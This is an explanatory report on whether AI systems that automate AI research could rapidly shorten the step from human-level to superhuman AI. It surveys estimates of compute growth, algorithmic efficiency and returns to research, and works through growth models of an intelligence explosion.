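# Does AI that speeds up AI research shorten the step from human-level to superhuman AI? Computing power, algorithms and labour as inputs

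## What goes into AI progress, and which gap is in question?

AI research is the work of making artificial intelligence systems more capable, or cheaper to build and run. People did all of it for most of the field's history, but AI systems now write most of the code at the leading companies, run experiments and sometimes suggest them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the AI company Anthropic, where AI did 1% of the research and development work in March 2026 and 26% in August while people supervised it only at a high level. Better AI can do more of this work, and the work produces better AI, so progress may feed on itself. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, or an intelligence explosion in its extreme form, where years of advances fit into months or less. Researchers disagree about whether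 the feedback is strong enough to shorten the time between AI that matches human researchers and AI that far exceeds them.

### The inputs

Developers can improve a model by scaling up, which means putting more computing power and data into existing methods, or by finding better methods. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the research organisation Forethought gives OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as an example of scaling up. GPT-3 was basically a larger GPT-2, but it could hold a conversation and write working code, while GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text.

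Computing power, or compute, has three uses. Training compute goes into producing a released model, and a single training run can last three months or more. Experimental compute goes into testing research ideas. Inference compute runs finished models, whether they are answering customers or doing research. These uses largely compete for the same chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) still models them separately, because a shortage of any one could hold back progress even if the others were plentiful.

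Labour comes from people and from AI. The leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. Chan and colleagues measure AI labour in researcher-equivalents. They divide the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) a developer's chips can generate in a day by the number a model generates on a task that takes a human researcher a day. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and a day's research task takes about 500,000, which gives 20 million researcher-equivalents. Chan and colleagues put the uncertainty at a factor of ten either way.

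This generous estimate of what might become possible assumes that AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models, and that OpenAI would use all its inference compute for research, leaving none for customers. It also counts researchers without considering their talent, and Chan and colleagues concede that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. Even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, AI labour would still be far larger than the human research staff of any AI company.

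Data is the text, images and records of solved problems that models learn from. Chan and colleagues report that, on current trends, the supply of internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, developers get around this by letting a model attempt problems and learn from the attempts that a computer can check. This is harder in biology, where checking an answer may mean waiting for laboratory results.

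Human labour, AI labour and experimental compute together make up research effort. Research effort produces algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method needs half the compute for the same result, efficiency has doubled. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the compute needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which is between nine and ten doublings of efficiency.

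Some advances don't fit this definition. OpenAI made ChatGPT by training an existing model, GPT-3.5, to hold a useful dialogue and putting it behind a simple interface. Forethought uses this as an example of progress that is hard to quantify, because nobody can easily say how much compute the change was equivalent to. It therefore separates efficiency improvements, where a model does the same thing with less compute, from capability improvements, where it does something new or does it better. The distinction is blurry, because a developer can use the compute it saves to train a larger and more capable model.

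### Effective compute

Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it grows about tenfold a year. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing and spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, so physical compute grows by a factor of 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75. Algorithmic efficiency roughly triples, which gives 3.75 × 3 = 11.25, rounded down to ten in the report. At tenfold a year, effective compute would grow a thousandfold in three years.

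By the same numbers, effective compute would grow threefold a year instead of elevenfold if physical compute stopped growing. To make up the difference, algorithmic efficiency would have to double about 2.2 times as often as it does now. That is demanding, but perhaps not unrealistic for a research force thousands of times larger.

The multiplication is a simplification. Some estimates put the growth of algorithmic efficiency nearer sixfold than threefold a year. A bigger problem is that some advances, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, save a lot of compute in large models and very little in small ones. These gains depend partly on growth in physical compute, so the two factors are less independent than the formula implies.

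### Two measures of capability

Effective compute is an input and does not directly measure what a model can do. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, measure this, but models improve so quickly that a benchmark soon stops distinguishing between them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. When several models have taken both an easy test and a hard one, their scores show how far apart the tests are in difficulty, which makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test.

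The research group Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which drew on 41 benchmarks as of June 2026. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. A highly specialised model can score low despite being excellent in its own field, and a developer can raise a model's score by training it for the benchmarks. The index does not measure work that no benchmark covers.

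The other measure is the time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Testers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and a fitted curve relates their chance of success to the time people took. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. It measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the AI works. An AI with a two-hour horizon usually needs much less than two hours for a task that takes a person that long.

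An AI with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

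The tasks are also tidier than most real work, because they are self-contained, have clear instructions and can be graded by a computer. METR (2026) warns that time horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and that nobody can convert a time horizon directly into a research speed-up. The estimates also have wide error bars. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under 2 hours to over 20.

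Judgement is probably the most important omission for automating AI research. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds the relevant abilities increasingly hard to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one of the new tasks, in which models had to design evaluations for METR's researchers and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

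A claim that AI progress is speeding up needs to specify the scale, because linear growth on one of these measures can be exponential growth on the other. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, so a steady gain of 15 points a year would mean an eightfold annual increase in the time horizon. Even equal multiples of the time horizon may not be equal steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

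### The two ends of the gap

The gap begins at full automation of AI research, when AI can do every task involved at least as well as human researchers and at no higher cost. Cunningham and colleagues use almost the same threshold, and add that companies could still employ people after reaching it, because of regulation or slow adoption. The gap ends when AI is far better than the best human experts in most fields, so superhuman skill at chess or protein folding alone would not qualify.

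Other authors draw the lines elsewhere. Genewein and colleagues start from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. The median human cannot do frontier AI research, so this starting point may come well before full automation. Their end point, artificial superintelligence (ASI), would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, and do so perhaps ten times faster. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers sets both points by comparison with individual minds, starting from an average human and placing superintelligence as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse.

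The definitions differ partly because they serve different purposes. A growth model has to specify when people stop being a scarce input to research, whether or not the AI is generally intelligent. AI already exceeds people at many tasks and fails at others, so there is no single day on which it reaches human level. People can also do more with better tools, so Genewein and colleagues limit their imaginary experts to the technology of 2010. Otherwise, the experts could match any superintelligence by building one and giving it the problem.

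These choices change the length of the gap. Chan and colleagues think AI research may be automated before most other work, because it is digital and has many clear measures of success. If so, AI could be far better than people at designing AI while still lagging in fields that depend on slow physical experiments. AI that is superhuman across fields would then be further away than progress within AI research suggests.

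The gap raises two questions that people often merge: when AI research will be fully automated, and how fast progress will be afterwards. Forecasts of the arrival date differ widely, and it depends on how soon AI masters the last tasks that human researchers still do. The pace afterwards depends on what a huge AI workforce can achieve with the chips it has. Progress could still be fast if automation arrives late, and a delay may even make it faster, because developers would have more hardware on which to run AI researchers. If physical compute kept growing 3.75-fold a year, a two-year delay would give them about fourteen times as much.

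Forethought expects the pace of progress to jump shortly after full automation, because the number of researchers would rise so steeply, and treats any further acceleration as a separate matter. The two are easy to confuse in arguments about explosions. If the pace rose tenfold and then stayed there, ten years of progress at the old rate would still take one year.

### Good's argument and the feedback loop

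The argument for an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, and that it would probably exist before the end of the twentieth century.

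Even if a machine can design a better one, the process that follows may not speed up or even go very far. Concluding that it will requires a hidden assumption, which Chalmers identifies as the "proportionality thesis". It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a 10% gain in one generation instead led to a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on, every machine would design a better one, but the total gain would never exceed about 21%.

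Good's argument also leaves out time, but Chalmers quotes a 1996 version by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that includes it. In it, computing speed doubles every two years of researchers' working time. Once the researchers are computer programs, each doubling makes them twice as fast, so the next doublings take one year, six months, three months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This holds only if each doubling takes the same amount of research as the one before, and in most fields where economists have checked, it takes more.

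Sceptics support this point with evidence from hardware. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad notes that the number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, while exponential hardware gains brought only linear gains in chess, Go and weather prediction. This is evidence against intelligence rising in simple proportion to computing power. It is weaker evidence about AI research, because the issue there is how much research a better system can do, and a linear gain on one scale may be a large gain in useful work.

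Growth models are meant to address the weakness in Good's argument by replacing intelligence with quantities that researchers can estimate. Better algorithms raise effective compute, which lets developers build more capable AI or run more copies of it. The extra AI labour adds to research effort, which produces better algorithms. If human labour and computing power stay fixed, progress accelerates only if each gain in efficiency adds more research effort than the next equal gain requires.

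New ideas get harder to find, which is one brake on this loop. Chan and colleagues note that in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers, because earlier ones had already made the easier discoveries. Extra researchers also duplicate each other's work, and some problems can't be solved until others are.

The other constraint is the computing power that experiments need. If 20 million AI researchers had to share the experimental compute that now serves a few thousand people, each would have several thousand times less of it. Running the AI researchers would also take up chips that could have run experiments.

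## How fast do AI algorithms improve?

The strength of the feedback loop depends partly on how fast algorithms become more efficient. The usual estimate is that efficiency triples each year. Newer estimates range from about threefold to more than tenfold a year, but they don't all measure the same thing.

The basic method is to fix a level of performance and track how much compute is needed to reach it. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites an example from image recognition. Hernandez and Brown re-implemented newer models and found that these could match AlexNet, the best image classifier in 2012, with 44 times less training compute.

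Language models are harder to compare, because large ones are expensive to retrain and developers often don't publish how much compute they used. So researchers work from the results of existing models, in one of two ways. They can pick a narrow band of performance and fit a trend line to the models that reached it with less and less compute, or they can fit an equation that relates performance, compute and date across all the models.

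Drawing trend lines requires few assumptions, but there are often only a handful of models to draw them through. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay by Anson Ho, shows how this can produce an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the training compute. A line through these two models would imply a fivefold gain every month, or more than 200 million-fold in a year.

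### The historical baseline

Ho and colleagues collected results for more than 400 language models, mostly from published papers, and fitted an equation to the 231 for which they had enough information. These models date from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by pretraining loss, or how badly a model predicts unseen text, on standard collections such as Wikipedia articles.

They started from a scaling law, an equation for how loss falls as developers use larger models and more data:

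L = E + a/Nᵅ + b/Dᵝ

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its dataset were. The other two terms are the errors from a finite model and finite data, and they shrink as N and D grow. The constants a, b, α and β come from fitting the equation to real models.

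This equation has no date in it. Ho and colleagues added one by assuming that better methods have the same effect as a larger model and more text. After t years of progress, a model with N parameters performs like an older one with N·eᵍᵗ parameters, and its training text is worth D·eʰᵗ of the old text:

L = E + a/(N·eᵍᵗ)ᵅ + b/(D·eʰᵗ)ᵝ

Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of training data, so the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is the sum of the growth rates of effective model size and effective data. For example, if effective model size doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, efficiency would double every 8 months.

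They tried about 90 versions of the equation and tested each on data left out of the fit. Their preferred version sets E to zero because they could not estimate it reliably from their data. It implies that the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, so efficiency grows about 2.7-fold a year, usually rounded to three. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, equivalent to yearly growth of between about 1.8-fold and 6.3-fold. Using updated data, Epoch AI calculated a much wider interval for yearly growth, from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

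Pooling the ten versions that predicted best gives a slightly shorter halving time of 7.8 months. On that basis, Ho and colleagues put the total gain between 2014 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold. They urge caution about that number because they saw no gain even half as large in their data. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so scaling up probably contributed more to progress than better algorithms did. The transformer alone gave a roughly sevenfold gain, equivalent to nearly two years of average algorithmic progress.

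The method has two weaknesses that more data of the same kind would not fix. Developers tended to adopt better algorithms and larger models at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The equation also wrongly assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given date. According to Epoch AI, the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption can bias estimates in either direction, and that in one case the true growth rate might be nine times slower than estimated.

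### Timing GPT-2

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is small enough by today's standards for hobbyists to reproduce. In a public speedrun, contestants race to train a model from scratch that predicts held-out text about as well as GPT-2 did. Because the target is fixed, a faster time on the same hardware means a better training method.

The 700-fold improvement that Cunningham and colleagues report for 2019 to 2026 is a fall in this training time. It averages about 2.5-fold a year, close to the baseline from Ho and colleagues. Contestants have found gains in many parts of the process, using a new optimiser called Muon (the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training), better ways of encoding the position of each word, and lower-precision arithmetic. Lower precision makes each calculation faster without reducing the number of calculations, so training time and training compute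 are slightly different measures, even on identical chips.

Experiments on small models miss some of what matters at the frontier. Some ideas save far more compute in large models than in small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues could reproduce less than a tenfold gain at small scale, out of the estimated 22,000-fold gain. Other ideas work on small models but fail on large ones. The speedrun also covers only text prediction. Training on human feedback and training models to reason through problems are now central to how developers make models useful, but Epoch AI points out that either would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2.

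### Newer estimates for training

These later stages are called post-training, and the baseline leaves them out. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) captures some of their effect by replacing pretraining loss with METR's time horizon.

They first had to find out how much the time horizon lengthens when compute increases but the algorithms stay the same. They compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because the members of each family share nearly the same training methods. They found that 1% more training compute lengthened the time horizon by about 0.45%.

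In round numbers, the time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or grew 3.3-fold a year. If each 1% increase in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by 0.45%, that growth requires about 14 times as much effective compute every year. Training compute grew roughly fourfold a year, so better algorithms must have supplied the remaining factor of 3.5.

Whitfill and colleagues reach the same estimate with the full data, but their 95% interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold. The result is very sensitive to the 0.45 figure, which comes from only two families of models. If the true figure were 0.35, the same arithmetic would give more than sevenfold a year.

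Fitting trends to recent models gives much higher estimates. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, looks at models from 2023 to 2025 that reached some level of capability with less training compute than any model before them. The compute needed to reach a given level fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year. This is the speed at which developers catch up with a level that somebody has already reached. Catching up may be a lot faster than progress at the frontier, because followers can copy methods that others have shown to work and train on the leading models' output.

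In the Epoch AI essay, Ho's best guess is that the algorithms used in all of training, including post-training, improve tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. This is a personal judgement based on existing estimates, and Ho says it might change from day to day. There is some concrete evidence that progress is at least several-fold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, which implies an improvement of two- to fivefold a year.

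Epoch AI found only one estimate of the yearly rate of progress from post-training alone, an informal figure of threefold from Anthropic, given without any reasoning. Multiplying this by the threefold rate for pretraining gives ninefold, which is close to Ho's guess, but the agreement means little because the post-training figure is itself a guess. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the rate of algorithmic progress at about fourfold a year in 2025.

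### The falling cost of running AI

More efficient training lets a developer build a more capable model with the same chips. How many copies the developer can then run depends on inference efficiency, or how little compute the finished model needs to do a task. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that inference efficiency is what matters for the supply of AI labour. If each copy working as a researcher needs half as much compute, the same chips can run twice as many.

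Companies rarely disclose how much compute their models use, so researchers infer it from prices. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying its price per token by the number of tokens it used. Among models that offered the best value when they were released, the cost of achieving a given score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, fell by a factor of 5.3 per year.

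A falling price can also reflect cheaper chips or thinner profit margins, and Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove both effects. They looked separately at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because competition should keep the price of running them close to cost. That price fell 4.6-fold a year. They divided this by the improvement in hardware, about 1.4-fold a year, and estimated that algorithms improved 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold.

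This estimate depends heavily on the choice of models. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, whether or not it was good value, the price of a given score fell only 1.2-fold a year. Hardware improved faster than that, which leaves no algorithmic progress. The estimate also depends on the level of performance. Before correcting for hardware, the price fell 1.7-fold a year for the lowest band of scores and 31-fold for the highest.

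Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates for Epoch AI that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The estimate tracks the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost depends on hardware and profit margins as well as algorithms. Removing a 1.4-fold hardware gain would leave a fall of about ninefold a year, some of which may come from competition.

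*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) illustrates the trend with OpenAI's o3, which in January 2025 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts the fall at roughly 725-fold. That is around 80-fold a year, so the example is far from typical even by Roodman's measure.

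Prices across the whole market have fallen much more slowly. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a quality-adjusted price index from 3,208 models and 86 providers. The index fell by about half each year over 2025 and 2026. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' greater use of tokens outweighed the lower price per token. The index is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data changed its yearly rate by a factor of about 1.6.

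Zhu and Roodman can both be right, because someone who always switches to the cheapest adequate model will see costs fall much faster than the market as a whole. For AI research, Roodman's approach is probably the better guide to tasks that existing models already do well, since a developer can choose the most efficient model for each. But research may also need the best model available, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. A growing stock of chips could therefore run many more AI researchers of last year's quality, but not many more of the newest ones.

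### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each estimate counts. The ranges in the table are 95% intervals for Ho and colleagues and for Whitfill and colleagues, 90% for Gundlach and colleagues and 80% for Epoch AI. Scher's range covers the results of different ways of doing the analysis.

| Estimate | What falls | Period | Factor per year | Includes post-training? | Includes hardware and price effects? |
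|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute for a fixed loss | 2012–2023 | 2.7 (1.8–6.3) | No | No |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Training compute for a fixed time horizon | 2019–2025 | 3.5 (2–37) | Partly | No |
| Scher | Least training compute for a fixed capability score | 2023–2025 | 16–60 | Yes | No |
| Epoch AI | Training compute for fixed capabilities | Best guess in 2026 | 10 (2–50) | Yes | No |
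| Gundlach and colleagues | Inference cost of a fixed science score | 2024–2025 | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) | Yes | Mostly removed |
| Roodman | Least cost of a fixed score | Since 2023 | 13 | Yes | Yes |
| Zhu | Market price, adjusted for quality | 2025–2026 | 2 | Yes | Yes |

Several of the figures are close to three, but they confirm each other less than they seem to, because training and inference efficiency can change separately. A developer can make a good model cheaper to run by using more compute beforehand, either by training a small model for much longer than usual or by distilling it, which means training it on the output of a larger model. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold this way takes between 10 and 100 times as much training compute. Some of the fall in inference costs therefore comes from extra training, which would be harder to keep adding if the supply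 of chips stopped growing.

Better data accounts for another part of the disagreement. Ho and colleagues can't tell whether a model improved because its algorithm learns more from the same text or because its developer chose better text, and they count both as algorithmic progress. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that data is the larger part. Developers used to train on raw web pages. They now filter their data heavily, generate some of it with other models, and choose it to teach the skills they want. Millidge suspects that Llama 2, an older model, still contains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008 than the newer Qwen3. Nobody tests for that, so a developer who drops such material seems to have found a more efficient algorithm.

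This would help explain a puzzle about the tenfold estimate. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so if efficiency rose tenfold a year, it should be about a million times more efficient. Ho finds it hard to believe that algorithms alone could produce such a gain, because the designs of the two models aren't that different.

Distillation can also make progress look faster than it is. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of a model called BERT and took 3% of the compute to train. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT depends on. Distillation helps a developer catch up, but it doesn't give the leading developer a more capable model for the same compute. Ho is still not convinced that data explains all of the fast progress, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

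If Millidge is right, the feedback loop could still work, because AI systems can write and filter training data and build the practice tasks that developers use in post-training. But AI labour would have to be good at a different kind of research.

Missing data also makes recent progress hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues describe the compute estimates for models released since 2024 as uncertain, and almost no developer publishes its post-training compute. Scher had to leave out proprietary models without good compute estimates, and thinks this probably makes the result too low. The threefold figure is therefore best supported for pretraining up to 2023. For training as a whole since then, both threefold and tenfold are plausible.

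Algorithmic efficiency doubles about every seven and a half months if it grows threefold a year, and about every three and a half months if it grows tenfold. Tadepalli combines four estimates, giving half the weight to the 3.2-fold figure for inference, and gets about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. In Tadepalli's simulations, learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether AI progress can accelerate on its own, more than learning all the other inputs together.

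## When does AI improving AI speed up, and when does it fade?

Today's rate of improvement gives only the starting speed. Whether progress speeds up or fades after full automation depends on how much research each further doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in Forethought's 2025 report. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double algorithmic efficiency. After two months, the same chips can therefore run two AI researchers.

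Suppose each doubling of the workforce takes three times as many papers as the one before. The second doubling takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The third takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months. The workforce keeps doubling, but each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress fades.

If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the one before, the second takes a month and a half and the third about five weeks, so progress accelerates. The dividing line between speeding up and fading is a factor of two, where the papers needed and the researchers available increase equally fast and every doubling takes two months.

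### The law of motion

The general version is an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe productivity growth in whole economies:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and E is research effort. (E and β are unrelated to the same letters in the scaling law for pretraining loss.) Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

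(1/A) · dA/dt = E^λ / A^β

The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles growth, but at λ = 0.6 it multiplies growth by only 2^0.6, or about 1.5.

The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find. At β = 0, a fixed number of researchers could raise efficiency by the same percentage every year. At β = 1, their percentage gain would halve each time efficiency doubled.

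The returns to research, r, are the ratio of the two exponents, λ/β. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) solve the equation and show that A^β rises in proportion to cumulative research effort, after a discount for duplication. If λ is 1, there is no discount, so doubling cumulative effort doubles A^β. A itself then doubles 1/β times, which equals r. In the toy model, r is about 0.63 when each doubling of A takes three times as many papers as the last, and about 1.7 when it takes one and a half times as many.

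While people do the research, better algorithms do not add researchers, so nothing in the equation feeds on itself. Full automation changes this. If the stock of chips is fixed and AI does all the work, doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, so E is proportional to A. Putting A in place of E gives

(1/A) · dA/dt = c · A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant that depends on the number of chips. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises. That is the same as r being above 1. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls, and if r is exactly 1, it stays the same. The derivation treats labour as the only input to research and assumes that no task is left for people.

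Any β above zero means that ideas are getting harder to find, but progress can still accelerate as long as β is smaller than λ. Evidence that research is getting harder therefore can't rule out an explosion unless it also shows how fast the difficulty is rising.

### A worked example

Eth and Davidson guess that a huge AI workforce might cut the doubling time of efficiency to a month or two. The table starts from one month, with λ assumed to be 0.6. Each doubling then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

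| r | β | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 11% longer | 2.5 months | 17 months |
| 1 | 0.6 | Same length | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 7% shorter | 0.54 months | 7.5 months |
| 3 | 0.2 | 24% shorter | 0.08 months | 3.9 months |

The tenth doubling takes about two and a half days at r = 3 but 16 days at r = 1.2, so crossing the threshold does not by itself produce a very sudden change.

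Progress can be fast even while it is slowing. Ten doublings make AI about a thousand times more efficient. At today's pace of threefold a year, that takes more than six years, but at r = 0.8 it would take 17 months. The pace would keep falling, but it would take about five years, and nearly twenty doublings, to return to today's level. In the first year or two, how far the pace jumps at full automation may therefore matter more than whether r is slightly above or below 1.

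Whether each doubling is shorter or longer than the last depends on r, but the size of the change also depends on λ. If researchers never duplicated each other's work (λ = 1), each doubling at r = 3 would be 37% shorter than the last instead of 24%.

### Returns to research in other fields

Researchers can estimate r from past growth rates. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, E^λ / A^β must have stayed constant, meaning effort grew just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. Then r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles twice each time effort doubles, r is 2. Erdil and colleagues recommend this method only for rough calculations and warn that it can be misleading when λ is small.

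The best-known application is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. For the United States as a whole, they measured research output by total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing spending on intellectual property by the earnings of men with at least four years of higher education. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew 1.41% a year and the estimated number of researchers grew 5.15% a year, which gives an r of about 0.27. Bloom and colleagues' own estimate is 0.32. With an r of 0.32, doubling cumulative research raises productivity by only about a quarter.

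The evidence for this number is weaker than it looks. Erdil and colleagues refitted the data with a model that allows for random variation and got 0.25, close to the original. But productivity and the number of researchers rose together so smoothly that their correlation is 0.97, so 67 years of data give about as much information for telling λ and β apart as three independent observations. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that λ is zero, which would mean that extra researchers had no effect. They conclude that anyone who thinks more researchers drove American productivity must have other reasons.

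Davidson earlier estimated an r of about 7 for computing hardware over the long run, and about 5 for AI chips between 2006 and 2022. Eth and Davidson say these figures may be somewhat too high. Even so, r seems to be more than ten times larger for chips than for the economy as a whole. Other industries are therefore a poor guide to AI, and any useful estimate has to come from software, preferably from AI itself.

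### Chess, vision and language

Computer chess has the best data. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, have tested and recorded its improvements since 2013. Erdil and colleagues converted its gains in playing strength into savings in compute, counting about 99 points on the Elo rating scale as a doubling of efficiency. They also had to allow for sudden jumps, such as the one in 2020 when the developers added a neural network. They estimate r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This implies a range of roughly 0.5 to 1.1, mostly below the threshold.

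AI research has no comparable record. For image recognition, Erdil and colleagues estimated r at about 1.4, with a 90% interval from 0.8 to 2.4, using an average rate of efficiency growth and the number of researchers in the field. The same approach gave 1.6 for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The estimates for two older kinds of software were 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles and 1.1 for programs that find the best way to allocate resources under constraints.

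Eth and Davidson also give a rough figure of 4 for algorithms in general. It comes from comparing two growth rates: the median family of algorithms became 28% more efficient each year on problems with large datasets, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew about 7% a year. They advise readers to be especially sceptical of this estimate, since programmers mostly do not invent algorithms.

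They give image recognition more weight than chess because it is closer to modern AI. They then adjust the estimates upwards. Gains from fine-tuning a finished model or giving it better tools multiply the gains from better training, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities that efficiency figures don't measure might double it again. Their best guess is that r is between 1 and 4, before any allowance for fixed hardware. Both adjustments are judgements, and without them the estimates from AI would be much closer to 1.

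*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates an r of 1.89 for language models, the field that matters most, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. It measures research effort by the number of papers published on a subject, which partly accounts for some researchers producing more than others. For computer vision it estimates 1.26, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.09, and for reinforcement learning the interval is 0.38 to 2.71.

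Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1. That interval also depends on how fast their efficiency grows, which could be anywhere from threefold to tenfold a year. Ho and Whitfill had no year-by-year record of efficiency, so they assumed it grew at a constant rate.

It is also unclear what A should measure. The number of AI researchers depends on inference efficiency, but most estimates of r for AI use training efficiency. Chan and colleagues note that these estimates fit the model only if a system trained with twice as much effective compute does the work of two researchers. Nobody knows whether it does. The true r is higher than estimated if the system does the work of more than two researchers, and lower if it does the work of fewer.

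Tadepalli avoids the problem by relying mainly on inference efficiency. The calculation divides an efficiency growth rate of 0.92 by a research growth rate of 0.86. Both rates are in natural logarithms and correspond to about 2.5-fold and 2.4-fold growth a year. The resulting r of 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) means that algorithms have improved at almost the same rate as the leading companies have added staff.

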